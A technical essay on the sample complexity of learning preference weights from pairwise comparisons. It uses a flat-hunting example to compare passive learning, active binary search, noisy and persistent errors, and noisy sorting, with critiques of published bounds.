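Weights that predict every choice in the file may still be far from the client's true weights. Flat B is better than flat C on every feature, with Δ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.2), so a client who cares only about light and a client who cares only about quiet would both pick B. If every pair in the file is like this one, the agent can predict every choice without seeing the answers, so the answers carry no information about the weights.

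Ge and colleagues formalize this in Theorem 8. Noise-free answers to such pairs are the same for all weights, so any learner is equally likely to produce a given estimate whether the true weights are (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0). These weights are √2 apart, so no estimate can be closer than √2/2, or about 0.71, to both. The learner therefore misses by 0.71 or more at least half the time for at least one of the two clients, however long the file is. The theorem as stated rules out any target error below 1, measured as squared distance, but the proof supports this only for targets below one half. With three features, a learner can keep the squared distance to at most 2/3 by always guessing equal weights.

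The possible weights form a triangle because they are non-negative and add up to 1. Each corner represents a client who cares about only one feature. An answer removes any weights inconsistent with it, which lie on one side of the line w·Δ = 0, and the weights that remain are called the version space. When the client picks A over B, the answer removes 62% of the triangle, including the corner for clients who care only about quiet. For B and C, the line misses the triangle, so the answer removes nothing. If answers contain no errors and the learner makes no assumptions about errors, a passive learner has to wait for comparisons that happen to narrow the version space around the true weights.

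Random pairs would rarely produce a file without any trade-offs. If scores are independent, one of two random flats is better on all three features a quarter of the time, and with ten features this happens once in 512 pairs. But an agent who regularly shows a poor flat just before a good one, to make the good one look better, would build up the kind of file that Theorem 8 describes.

### Learning from mistakes

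Now let the client follow the logistic model with β = 10. B is better than C by 0.29, so the client picks B 94.8% of the time. From this rate, the agent can work out the gap, as with unlimited answers to any pair, and

0.2 × w₁ + 0.5 × w₂ + 0.2 × w₃ = 0.29,

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on light, quiet and closeness. Since the weights add up to 1, the left side equals 0.2 + 0.3 × w₂, so the weight on quiet is 0.3. Suppose there is also a flat D, with scores of (0.7, 0.9, 0.6), which is better than B on every feature. The client picks D over B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.20 and gives a weight of 0.5 on light. That leaves 0.2 for closeness. The agent has found all the weights from two pairs that would have revealed nothing if the client had never erred.

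This takes many answers. After 100 comparisons of B and C, the estimated weight on quiet has a standard error of 0.15, half the weight, and reducing the error to 0.03 takes about 2,500 comparisons. The method also relies on mistakes following the logistic curve exactly. If one answer in ten were random, the client would pick B 90.3% of the time, and an agent who didn't know about the random answers would estimate the weight on quiet as 0.08. If the client made mistakes at a constant rate, as before, the agent could learn nothing about the size of the gap.

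A real file contains many different pairs and few repetitions, so the agent can't measure a choice rate for each pair. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights under which the recorded answers are most probable. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that under the logistic model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

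‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C × √((m + log(1/δ)) / n),

where ŵ is the estimate, n is the number of comparisons and C doesn't depend on n. Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences, which is the average of ΔΔᵀ over the file. For any list of errors v = ŵ − w, the covariance norm ‖v‖_Σ is the square root of the average of (v·Δ)². Since v·Δ is the error in the estimated utility gap, the norm measures how far off the estimated gaps typically are for the pairs in the file.

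This also shows that the near-ties of Theorem 2 do little harm. If the agent ranks two flats wrongly, its estimate of the utility gap between them must be off by at least the true gap. The average utility the client would lose by following the agent's predictions on the pairs in the file is therefore no greater than the covariance norm. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n however many near-ties there are, and it does not require the pairs to be well-behaved.

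But the covariance norm doesn't measure errors in the weights that have no effect on the choices in the file. Suppose the flats in the file are all in towers, where higher floors are both brighter and quieter, so that any two flats differ in light by as much as they differ in quiet. The choices then depend on the weights for light and quiet only through their sum, which is 0.8. Weights of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) fit the file as well as the true weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the covariance norm of the difference between them is zero. An agent using the wrong weights predicts the choices between tower flats perfectly but recommends B over A, because B is darker and quieter and the client has never had to choose between light and quiet.

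The eigenvalues of Σ show how well the file tests each trade-off. The smallest, λ, is the lowest average of (v·Δ)² over all directions v of length 1. If λ is zero, the weights can change in some direction without affecting any estimated gap. If λ is small but positive, the pairs provide little information about the trade-off in that direction. The ordinary distance between ŵ and w is at most the covariance norm of their difference divided by √λ, so reaching a weight error of ε takes on the order of (m + log(1/δ)) / (λε²) comparisons. If the differences in light and quiet varied separately in the towers, but only a fifth as much as in the rest of the city, measuring the trade-off between them would take about 25 times as many comparisons.

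Pairs without a trade-off can still have a smallest eigenvalue well above zero, as long as their differences point in different directions. The pairs B and C, and D and B, were enough to determine the weights because their differences are not proportional and the sum of the weights supplied the third equation. Repeating only B and C would have left the weights on light and closeness undetermined. The same applies to reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that a learner can meaningfully compare utilities only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If every comparison is between two texts of the same kind, the data give no basis for ranking a poem against an essay.

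Theorem 7 extends the bound of Zhu and colleagues to other response models. It requires a number γ > 0 such that

F′(z)² − F″(z) × F(z) ≥ γ

for all z, where F′ and F″ are the first and second derivatives of F. Under this condition, the logarithm of the likelihood curves downwards in every direction that the file tests, so no weights far from the best fit can explain the answers nearly as well. No response model can meet the condition for gaps of unlimited size, because F flattens out. But gaps between options with features from 0 to 1 and weights adding up to 1 never exceed 1, and on that range the logistic and Gaussian models both meet it. The logistic model with 10% random answers and β = 10 does not, because the condition fails for gaps above about 0.15. This doesn't mean that maximum likelihood fails for such a client, only that the theorem doesn't cover them.

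### Do errors help?

Noise in the client's answers can make the problem either easier or harder, as Ge and colleagues note in their slides. Which happens depends on the pairs being compared. Taken alone, Theorem 8 and the bound for logistic answers seem to suggest that the client's mistakes help the agent.

Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, study pairs that are ideal for learning, with feature differences that follow a bell curve in every direction. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they find that the number of comparisons needed for a weight error of ε is

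- m / (β²ε²) if β is below about 1,
- m / (βε²) if β is between about 1 and 1/ε,
- m / ε if β is above about 1/ε.

With three features and ε = 0.05, these formulas give 1,200 comparisons at β = 1, 120 at β = 10 and 60 from β = 20 upwards. The more reliable the client, the fewer comparisons the agent needs, and a client who never errs is the easiest of all. (Typical gaps in this setting are about 1. Between random flats they are about 0.25, so a β of 10 for the flats corresponds to about 2.5 here.)

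When the client never errs, the agent infers the weights from near-ties, which show which side of a very fine trade-off the client is on. Only about a fraction ε of random pairs lie close enough to the plane to distinguish weights that are ε apart, which accounts for the 1/ε factor in m/ε. When β is finite, the agent learns mostly from pairs with utility gaps of up to about 1/β, where the answer is uncertain but still depends on the weights. Pairs with much larger gaps contribute little, because the client almost always gives the same answer.

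Zhu and colleagues' bound would suggest the opposite. Its constant C grows with 1/γ, where γ here is the variance of the answer to the most lopsided comparison possible. If the largest gap is 1 and the weights add up to 1, 1/γ is about 5 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 10. The proof allows for every pair in the file to be that lopsided, in which case a reliable client would reveal very little. With Hsu and Mazumdar's well-spread pairs, this penalty for reliability disappears. So errors help when the pairs offer no trade-offs but hurt when they offer many.

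### From the file to new options

The agent will usually want to use the weights on flats that differ from those in the file, and this can go badly. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which a learner that fits the weights by maximum likelihood and picks the option with the highest estimated utility loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. An option that rarely appears in the data can get a high estimate by chance. Their pessimistic remedy is to consider all the weights reasonably consistent with the data, rate each option by the lowest utility that any of them gives it, and pick the option with the highest rating. In the same problem, the loss then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

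Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, combine the two difficulties, near-ties and untested trade-offs, in a single bound on how many new pairs a learner ranks correctly. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of new pairs with a gap of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity),

where D is a constant and the complexity term shrinks as the file grows. Connectivity compares how much two candidate utility functions disagree about the pairs in the file with how much they disagree about the new options. For linear utilities it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. If all the new pairs are near-ties, the first term is zero for any useful k and the bound promises nothing, in line with Theorem 2. If the file leaves a trade-off untested, connectivity is zero and the bound again promises nothing.

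Their simulations with 16 items support part of this. Connectivity was lower when the rejected options were mostly very good or mostly very bad than when they were more mixed. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it was not always good when connectivity was high, because the true utility function may not depend on the trade-offs that are hard to learn.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which covers general requests to chatbots. The models trained on two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, ranked 74.0% and 74.8% of the test pairs correctly. SHP had smaller gaps than either, but about 5 times the connectivity of HH-RLHF and 18 times that of PKU-SafeRLHF, and the model trained on it reached 78.4%. UltraFeedback had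 less connectivity than SHP but larger gaps, and training on it gave 82.2%. The pattern fits the theory, but there were only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The correct answers for the test came from another reward model, so the accuracies don't directly measure agreement with people.

People who build such datasets can influence both quantities before collecting any answers. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies the same analysis to datasets whose preferred answer is the best of several samples. A learner given a fixed dataset cannot change which pairs it contains, but one that chooses the questions can ask directly about a missing trade-off. Ge and colleagues later use this approach to recover the weights even when the answers contain no errors.

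In the table, ε is the prediction error in the first row and the weight error in the second, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

| Goal | Noise-free answers | Logistic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new comparisons | About (m + log(1/δ)) / ε comparisons for any source of pairs (Theorem 1) | No number is enough for every source, because of near-ties (Theorem 2); a polynomial number if the pairs are well-behaved (Theorem 4) |
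| Recover the weights | Impossible if every pair has one option that is better on all features (Theorem 8); about m / ε if the pairs vary widely in all directions (Hsu and Mazumdar) | About (m + log(1/δ)) / (λε²) (Zhu and colleagues; Theorem 7 for similar models); impossible if the pairs leave a trade-off untested |

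## Searching for the weights with chosen questions

An agent who chooses the questions can ask about any trade-off missing from a file of past choices. Ge and colleagues give a systematic algorithm for choosing them. If the client never errs, it finds the weights to any accuracy with a handful of questions. If the client sometimes errs, they repeat each question many times and take the majority answer. This works, but it takes far more answers than they claim.

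### Halving the triangle

Each comparison divides the triangle of possible weights along a line, and a learner who chooses the comparison decides where that line falls. A noise-free answer shows which side of the line the true weights are on.

In Algorithm 1, the learner lays m−1 coordinate axes over the region of possible weights, where m is the number of features. Along the first axis, it finds the lowest and highest positions that the weights could still have, asks a question whose line runs midway between them, and discards the half that the answer rules out. It repeats this until the remaining range is no longer than 2ε/√(m−1), where ε is the acceptable weight error, and then does the same for each of the other axes. The weights must then lie in a box with sides of at most that length. Every point in the box is within ε of its centre, so the learner takes the centre as its estimate.

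For the flats, the first axis runs along the side of the triangle between the light and quiet corners. Position on this axis corresponds to w₁ − w₂, the weight on light minus the weight on quiet, which ranges from −1 to 1. The learner tests the midpoint, 0, by offering a flat with full marks for light and none for quiet against one with the reverse, which gives a feature difference of Δ = (1, −1, 0). A client with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 picks the bright flat, so the learner infers that w₁ − w₂ lies between 0 and 1.

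The next line is w₁ − w₂ = 0.5. Since the weights add up to 1, we can multiply the right side by w₁ + w₂ + w₃ and rearrange to get 0.5w₁ − 1.5w₂ − 0.5w₃ = 0. The learner therefore needs Δ = (0.5, −1.5, −0.5). No flat can score 1.5 more than another on quiet, but dividing every entry by 1.5 gives (0.33, −1, −0.33), which tests the same line. The second axis runs towards the closeness corner and corresponds to w₃.

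For a weight error of 0.1, the search goes as follows. The last column gives the share of correct answers from a client who follows the logistic model with β = 10.

| Question | Δ (light, quiet, closeness) | What a correct answer shows | Utility gap | Correct at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | w₁ − w₂ is above 0 | 0.20 | 88% |
| 2 | (0.33, −1, −0.33) | w₁ − w₂ is below 0.5 | 0.20 | 88% |
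| 3 | (0.60, −1, −0.20) | w₁ − w₂ is below 0.25 | 0.04 | 60% |
| 4 | (0.78, −1, −0.11) | w₁ − w₂ is above 0.125 | 0.07 | 66% |
| 5 | (−0.78, −0.78, 1) | w₃ is below 0.438 | 0.42 | 99% |
| 6 | (−0.28, −0.28, 1) | w₃ is below 0.219 | 0.02 | 56% |
| 7 | (−0.12, −0.12, 1) | w₃ is above 0.109 | 0.10 | 73% |

The centre of the remaining region is (0.512, 0.324, 0.164), which is 0.045 from the true weights. Other clients may need an eighth question, because each side of the box can be at most 0.2/√2 = 0.141 long. The first axis is 1.414 long and the second is up to 1.225, and at these lengths each must be halved four times to get below that limit.

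In general, the number of questions is on the order of m × log(√m/ε) (Theorem 9), so extra accuracy requires few extra questions. Reducing the acceptable error from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the maximum from 8 questions to 14, whereas Hsu and Mazumdar's figure of m/ε for well-spread random pairs grows tenfold. With ten features and an error of 0.1, 45 questions are always enough.

Any method that guarantees an error of at most 0.1 for every client needs at least five questions, so a cleverer scheme could not save many questions. Four yes-or-no answers lead to at most 16 different estimates. Circles of radius 0.1 around those estimates have a total area of at most 0.50, which is less than the triangle's area of 0.87, so some clients would lie outside all the circles.

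The learner has to find options with the required feature difference. As written, Algorithm 1 gives one option a score of zero on everything, so the other would need negative scores, which flats can't have. Splitting the difference between the two flats, as in the examples above, easily fixes this. Finding suitable texts is much harder, because someone has to write two answers whose measured features differ by exactly Δ. The proof allows some imprecision, because if the line misses its intended position by at most a tenth of the current range, each answer still removes at least two fifths of that range.

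### Repeating each question

Binary search can't recover from a serious mistake. At β = 10, the client gets question 1 wrong 12% of the time. The learner then discards the half of the triangle that contains the true weights, and even if it makes the best of every later question, its estimate ends up at least 0.19 from the truth. Asking all seven questions in the table once each would produce seven correct answers only about one time in eight. (A wrong answer to question 6 would do less harm, because its line passes close to the true weights.)

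Algorithm 2 repeats each question T times. If one option wins clearly, the learner trusts the majority and discards half of the range as before. If the vote is close, the learner stops searching along that axis and records the line it just tested. A close vote means the two flats have nearly the same utility, so the true weights must lie near the line. After searching every axis, the learner takes the point where the recorded lines cross, using the middle of the remaining range for any axis without a close vote.

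The learner treats a vote as close if the winner gets at most T × (p₀ − ½)/2 votes more than half, where p₀ is the rate at which the client picks the better option when the weights are ε/√(m−1) from the line. For a client with β = 10 and a weight error of 0.1, the formula in the proof sets T at 701, so a vote is close if each flat gets between 291 and 410 votes. In question 3, the better flat would get about 409 votes on average, so about half the time the vote would be close and the search along the first axis would end there with the line w₁ − w₂ = 0.25, which is 0.035 from the true weights.

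These vote counts assume that Δ has length 1. When answers contain no errors, the length is irrelevant, since multiplying Δ by a positive number changes neither the line nor the answer. But a logistic client makes fewer errors when Δ is scaled up. With Δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0), the utility gap in question 1 is 0.02, and at β = 10 the client picks the better flat 55% of the time. With Δ = (1, −1, 0), the gap is 0.2 and the client does so 88% of the time. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the learner needs about 270 answers to the short version but only three to the long version.

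So the learner should make the flats in a pair as different as the scores allow. But this produces strange options, such as a sunlit flat above a nightclub, which people may not judge as reliably as the formula predicts. Under the alternative response model, which divides the utility gap by the distance between the options' features, scaling up the differences between the flats would gain nothing.

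### How many answers repetition takes

Theorem 10 says that Algorithm 2 reaches a weight error of ε with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of answers of the order of log(1/δ) / (p₀ − ½)². The proof gives a more precise formula for the number of repeats:

T = 4/(p₀ − ½)² × log(1 / (1 − (1−δ)^(1/K))),

where K is the number of different questions. The logarithm is there because all K majorities have to be right together. Ge and colleagues do not work through any numbers. The figures that follow are not theirs, but come from putting three features and a 5% chance of failure into their formula.

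For a client with β = 1 and an acceptable weight error of 0.1, the distance ε/√(m−1) is 0.1/√2 = 0.0707, and the logistic formula gives p₀ = 1/(1 + exp(−0.0707)) = 0.5177. The square of p₀ − ½ is 0.000312, so the first factor is about 12,800. For all eight majorities to be right with probability 95%, each must be right with probability 0.95^(1/8) = 0.9936, so the second factor is log(1/0.0064) = 5.05. Multiplying the two factors gives about 64,700 repeats of each question, or 518,000 answers in total.

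| β | Acceptable weight error | p₀ | Repeats of each question | Questions | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.518 | 64,700 | 8 | 518,000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.509 | 270,000 | 10 | 2.7 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.670 | 701 | 8 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.587 | 2,760 | 10 | 28,000 |

A client with β = 1 is very unreliable. Even at the largest possible gap, this client chooses a perfect flat over one that scores zero on everything only 73% of the time. But the 5,600 answers needed at β = 10 are also far more than anyone would give. The proof uses twice as many repeats as Hoeffding's inequality, on which it relies, requires. Halving them still leaves 259,000 answers at β = 1 and 2,800 at β = 10.

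The paper gives a very different impression. Corollary 11 applies Theorem 10 to the logistic model and concludes that the number of answers is polynomial in m, 1/ε and log(1/δ), which is true. Ge and colleagues then compare the result with passive learning and call their bound "much better". For the comparison, which they repeat in their slides, they give the number of answers for active learning as being of the order of

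log(1/δ) / exp(ε/√(m−1)).

This expression can't be right, because it barely depends on ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the expression approaches log(1/δ), so a fixed number of noisy answers would be enough for any accuracy. Even noise-free answers can't do that, since n yes-or-no answers lead to at most 2ⁿ different estimates.

The error lies in the treatment of p₀ − ½. For small x, the logistic function with β = 1 satisfies F(x) − ½ ≈ x/4. Theorem 10 divides by the square of this quantity, with x = ε/√(m−1), which gives about 16(m−1)/ε². The proof multiplies the number of repeats by the number of questions, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to m. The total number of answers therefore grows as m²/ε², ignoring logarithms. This fits the table, where halving the acceptable error multiplies the number of answers by about five.

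The comparison also uses ε in two ways. In the passive figure, (m + log(1/δ))/ε, it is the squared weight error, while in the algorithm it is the plain distance. Measured as a distance, the passive figure is (m + log(1/δ))/(λε²), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the pairs. If no pair in the file has a Δ longer than 1, as in the analysis of Algorithm 2, λ can't be larger than 1/m. The passive figure is then at least of the order of m²/ε², and a file whose pairs vary equally in all directions reaches this minimum.

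When answers are logistic, the two bounds grow at the same rate, and neither shows that repeated binary search beats a good file. Choosing the questions still protects the learner from a bad file, because Algorithm 2 always includes questions about every trade-off.

### The cost of noise and the cost of voting

Noise makes the problem harder, but most of the increase from 8 answers to 518,000 comes from the way Algorithm 2 uses the answers. A standard result in statistics shows how much of the increase is unavoidable.

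Fisher information measures how much the learner can infer about the weights from an answer. For a logistic answer it is β² × p(1−p) × ΔΔᵀ, where p is the probability of picking the better option. The factor p(1−p) is largest when p is one half. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average, is at least the inverse of the total information.

Since the weights add up to 1, only the part of Δ that runs parallel to the triangle is informative. With scores between 0 and 1, its squared length is at most 8/3, which Δ = (1, −1, −1) achieves. The learner has to divide the information between two directions, so after n answers the average squared distance between the estimate and the true weights is at least

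4 × (m−1)² / (β² × (8/3) × n) = 6 / (β² × n).

For a typical error of 0.1 at β = 1, this requires at least 600 answers. The bound holds no matter how the learner uses earlier answers to choose each question, but it does not apply to biased estimates. For example, a learner who always guesses equal weights needs no answers, and the guess is only 0.22 from this client's weights, though it could be much further from someone else's.

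Very simple questions come close to the bound. For each feature, the learner can offer a flat that is perfect on that feature and zero on the other two, against a flat with the reverse scores. If w₁ is the weight on light, the gap between the bright flat and its opposite is w₁ − (1 − w₁) = 2w₁ − 1, so the choice rate gives w₁ directly. At β = 1, the client picks the flat that is perfect on light 50% of the time, the one perfect on quiet 40% and the one perfect on closeness 35%. The log-odds are 0, −0.4 and −0.6, which give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

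Asking each of these questions about 210 times (630 answers in all) gives a typical weight error of 0.1. Getting the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, as Algorithm 2 guarantees, takes about 1,900 answers. Noise therefore raises the number of answers needed from 8 to about 1,900, and voting accounts for the rest of the 518,000.

Voting takes many answers because it discards the size of the majority. At β = 1, the client picks the bright flat in question 1 about 55% of the time. 64,700 answers would determine this rate to within a fifth of a percentage point, which is enough to estimate w₁ − w₂ as 0.2, give or take 0.008. That is much more precise than the range of 0.125 that the search along the first axis eventually reaches. But the learner records only that w₁ − w₂ is above 0, and then asks question 2 another 64,700 times. Algorithm 2 also repeats easy questions as often as hard ones,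 although at β = 1 the majority on question 5 would be right 95% of the time after about 60 answers.

The three simple questions rely on choice rates following the logistic curve with a known β. Voting requires only that the better option win more than half the time, with a lower limit on how often it wins at a given distance from the line. This is an advantage when the shape of the curve is in doubt, but hardly enough to justify a factor of 270. It is also possible to use the size of the majority without repeating the same question thousands of times, by updating the probability of every possible set of weights after each answer.

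Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) state that, in line with the classical theory of estimation from noisy data, the best possible error for d features and n comparisons is of the order of d/n. The number of comparisons therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of features to keep the error the same. They show that if the person cares about only k of the features, the error falls to the order of (k/n) × log(d/k). For someone who cares about 3 features out of 50, this would cut the number of comparisons to about a sixth, ignoring constant factors. Knowing that most features don't matter to the person can thus save more comparisons than choosing the questions well.

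### Errors that vanish slowly near the line

How much a learner gains from choosing questions depends on how the error rate changes close to a tie. Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong whatever the utility gap. If the learner asks each of the eight questions seven times, all the majorities are right with a probability of 98%, so it needs only 56 answers. Even if four answers in ten are wrong, about 1,200 are enough. As in the noise-free case, the number of answers doesn't depend on the length of Δ or the distance between the true weights and the line, and each further halving takes relatively few extra answers.

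Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, work out this contrast for a single threshold. The learner looks for an unknown point θ between 0 and 1 by choosing positions x and getting noisy answers on whether x is above or below θ. Each axis in the search for the weights is a problem of this kind. They require the probability of a correct answer to exceed one half by at least

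µ × |x − θ|^(κ−1)

near the threshold, where µ is a positive constant. At κ = 1 the margin is µ however close x is to θ, as with constant errors. At κ = 2 it shrinks in proportion to the distance, as in the logistic model. They measure the learner's performance by excess risk, the extra share of answers it would predict wrongly because it has the threshold in the wrong place.

| Error rate near the threshold | Excess risk after n chosen questions | Excess risk after n random questions |
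|---|---|---|
| Constant (κ = 1) | Falls exponentially | 1/n |
| Approaches one half in proportion to distance (κ = 2) | 1/n | 1/n^(2/3) |
| Almost one half over a wide range (κ very large) | About 1/√n | About 1/√n |

With one wrong answer in ten and κ = 1, Castro and Nowak's bound on the error falls by a fifth for every two further answers. They prove that no active method can reduce the error faster than 1/n when κ = 2. In a simulation of this case with 1,000 randomly placed thresholds, their algorithm had a lower error than random questions at every sample size, and both error curves fell at the predicted rates. Their guarantee requires the learner to know κ and µ in advance.

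The proof of the limit compares two people whose thresholds are a small distance t apart. At κ = 2, their choice rates differ by at most about 2µt at any position, so the learner needs on the order of 1/t² answers to tell them apart, even if it puts every question in the best place. If the questions are random, only a share t land close enough to be useful, so the learner needs on the order of 1/t³ answers. An active learner therefore needs four times as many answers to halve the error in its threshold estimate, and a passive learner needs eight times as many.

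This advantage is absent from the calculation for Corollary 11, where active and passive learning grew at the same rate, because the two analyses assume different knowledge about errors. Castro and Nowak assume only a minimum margin near the threshold, so the learner can infer almost nothing about the threshold's location from answers to distant questions. A learner that knows errors follow a logistic curve can extrapolate from those answers. If the client picks the better flat 73% of the time at β = 1, the gap is 1, and the learner has located the tie without asking any questions near it. Good placement matters most when the learner can't rely on its response model far from a tie.

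### Ranking a fixed list

An agent may not be able to invent flats, and may only need to rank the ones on the market. Jamieson and Nowak study this problem for n items with d known features in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011). They assume that each person has an ideal point in the feature space and prefers items closer to it. Linear utility is a special case where the ideal point is very far away.

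The method takes the items in random order and places each new item among those it has already ranked. Before asking a question, the learner checks whether the earlier answers and the positions of the items already determine the answer, and asks only if they don't. As the ranking grows, the region that can contain the ideal point shrinks, and the chance that the learner needs to ask about a new comparison falls roughly as 1/k² after k items. If the person never errs, the learner needs only about d × log n questions on average.

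For 100 items with three features, there are 4,950 pairs and about 19 billion possible rankings, so any method needs at least 35 questions to tell all the rankings apart. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 features, Jamieson and Nowak's method never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions. By their formula, a learner choosing questions at random would have to ask nearly 4,000 of the 4,950 for an even chance of identifying the ranking. This is because a complete ranking has to order even nearly tied items, and random questions rarely include the particular pairs that determine their order.

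If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer. The number of answers needed then grows as d × log²(n/δ) / (1−2p)², where δ is again the chance of failure. The factor 1/(1−2p)² is 1.6 when one answer in ten is wrong and 25 when four in ten are. Jamieson and Nowak assume that p is the same for every pair, so this factor does not depend on how close the two items in a pair are.

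The second logarithm comes from making sure that every one of many majority votes is right. Research on sorting shows that a learner can avoid it. Sorting n items without features takes on the order of n × log n comparisons when every answer is correct. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) explains that repeating each comparison about log n times raises the total to n × log² n, but that Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal found a method that needs only on the order of n × log n. When the error rate is constant, noise therefore adds only a constant factor, and the extra logarithm comes from voting on each question separately.

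### When the client repeats the same mistake

All these methods assume that errors are independent each time a question is repeated. But a client who has just chosen the bright flat will probably remember it and choose it again, even if that choice was wrong. If the client gets each question wrong with a probability of 10% and always repeats the same answer, all eight majority answers in a binary search are correct only 43% of the time, no matter how often the learner repeats each question. Jamieson and Nowak call these errors persistent and consider them natural when one person gives all the answers. Independent errors fit a group better, since different people can vote on the same pair.

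Persistent errors limit what any learner can infer. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, assume that the learner gets a single answer for each pair of n items, and that each answer is right with probability ½ + γ, independently of the others. Even with an answer for every pair, the learner can't recover the exact order when n is large. The only evidence about which of two adjacent items in the true order ranks higher is one answer that may be wrong. Comparisons with other items don't help, because every other item ranks either above both or below both.

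The overall order is still easy to find approximately. Braverman and Mossel look for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. An order that differs from the true one on d pairs can fit the answers at least as well only if half or more of the answers about those pairs are wrong, which has probability at most exp(−2dγ²). With one answer in ten wrong, γ is 0.4, and an order that reverses 20 pairs has less than a 0.2% chance of fitting the answers as well as the true order. Very wrong orders are therefore unlikely to be chosen, even though there are many of them.

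They prove that, with high probability, the best order puts every item within O(log n) places of its true position, and that the average item is off by only a constant number of places, however large n is. The learner can find such an order with O(n log n) comparisons and never has to repeat a question. The items it can't put in order are close together in the ranking. If they are also close in utility, confusing them does the client little harm, but this isn't guaranteed because the model doesn't include utilities.

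Jamieson and Nowak deal with persistent errors by asking about other items instead of repeating the question. To decide whether the client prefers flat i to flat j, the learner picks a third flat k and asks the client to compare i with k and k with j. If the client prefers i to k and k to j, the learner records a vote for i. If both answers are reversed, it records a vote for j, and it ignores mixed answers. When k lies between the two and one answer in ten is wrong, the learner records a vote for the better flat 81% of the time and for the worse flat 1% of the time. When k is better or worse than both, the two kinds of vote are equally likely, so they cancel out on average. The method needs enough flats between i and j, and the learner skips flats that are too close to one it has already ranked.

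The researchers tested the method on people's judgements of how similar 100 audio recordings were. Nobody could be asked again, so any errors were persistent. For each recording, the learner ranked the others by similarity to it. With three features, it used 18.5% of the comparisons, and its rankings disagreed with 29% of the human judgements. Rankings based on the recordings' positions, fitted to all the judgements, disagreed with 21%. With two features, the learner used 14.5% of the comparisons, and the disagreement rates were 31% for its rankings and 23% for those based on the fitted positions. So most of the disagreement would have remained even with all the data, either because the judgements contained errors or because two or three features could not capture them.

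The same idea applies to the search for the weights. The learner can test the trade-off between light and quiet with two flats near the office, then with two flats an hour away, and then with two that differ by 0.8 on each feature instead of 1. Averaging the answers helps if the client's mistakes come from details of the particular flats, such as a misread score, but not if the client is wrong about the trade-off itself. Someone who has never lived above a bar may underestimate how much quiet matters to them, and would make that mistake with every pair of flats.

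## How errors change the best next question

Ge and colleagues' learner searches along one axis at a time. A more flexible learner scores every question it could ask next, asks the one with the highest score, updates its beliefs from the answer, and repeats. If the client never makes errors, a very simple score works well. Errors can make that score useless, and the best replacement depends on the kind of error.

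### Splitting the candidates evenly

Suppose the weights on light, quiet and closeness must be multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1. This leaves 66 candidates, and the agent has to find the client's. Asking about flats B and C is pointless, because B scores higher under all 66 candidates. Asking about A and B is better, because A scores higher under 25 candidates, B scores higher under 40, and they tie under one. Comparing a flat that has full marks for light and none for quiet with its reverse is better still, because each flat scores higher under 30 candidates and they tie under only six. Generalized binary search always asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, discards those inconsistent with the answer, and repeats until one is left.

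The rule looks only one question ahead, but when answers contain no errors this does limited harm. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, give the strongest guarantee known at the time. On average, the rule needs at most

ln(1/p_min) + 1

times as many questions as the best possible strategy, where p_min is the initial probability of the least likely candidate. For 66 equally likely candidates the factor is 5.2. Finding a strategy that always does better than a logarithmic factor is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it probably doesn't exist.

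For linear utilities, the rule does much better than this. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) proves that each question removes at least a third of the candidates if the learner can ask about any trade-off. This is because some question always splits the candidates nearly evenly or better. If a question to which most candidates would answer "the first flat" is gradually changed into the same question with the flats swapped, the candidates switch sides one at a time, so the split must be nearly even at some point. With 66 candidates, the rule therefore needs at most 11 questions. Any method needs at least seven in the worst case, because six answers can distinguish only 64 candidates.

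### Errors as extra candidates

Golovin and colleagues extend this approach to clients who make errors by treating every combination of weights and errors as a separate candidate. Each candidate determines all the answers, so the problem can be treated as noise-free again. The learner doesn't need to know which answers were wrong, so candidates with the same weights but different errors form one group, and the learner only has to find the right group.

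Generalized binary search ignores these groups, so it can ask far more questions than necessary. Suppose there are 100 possible questions and two types of client. Clients of type 1 answer "the first flat" to everything except one of questions 1 to 99, which they get wrong. Clients of type 2 make no errors, and answer "the first flat" to everything except question 100. This gives 100 possible patterns of answers, which we assume are equally likely. The answer to question 100 is enough to reveal the client's type. But every question splits the 100 patterns 99 to 1, so generalized binary search ranks them all equally. If it asks them in order, it needs about 50 questions on average, and nearly all of them serve only to identify which question the client got wrong.

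With n patterns, the rule takes about n/2 times as many questions as necessary. Breaking ties at random would reduce the average number of questions here from 50 to 34. If the type 2 pattern were slightly less likely than the others, the rule would take even more questions, because question 100 would then give the least even split and the rule would put it last.

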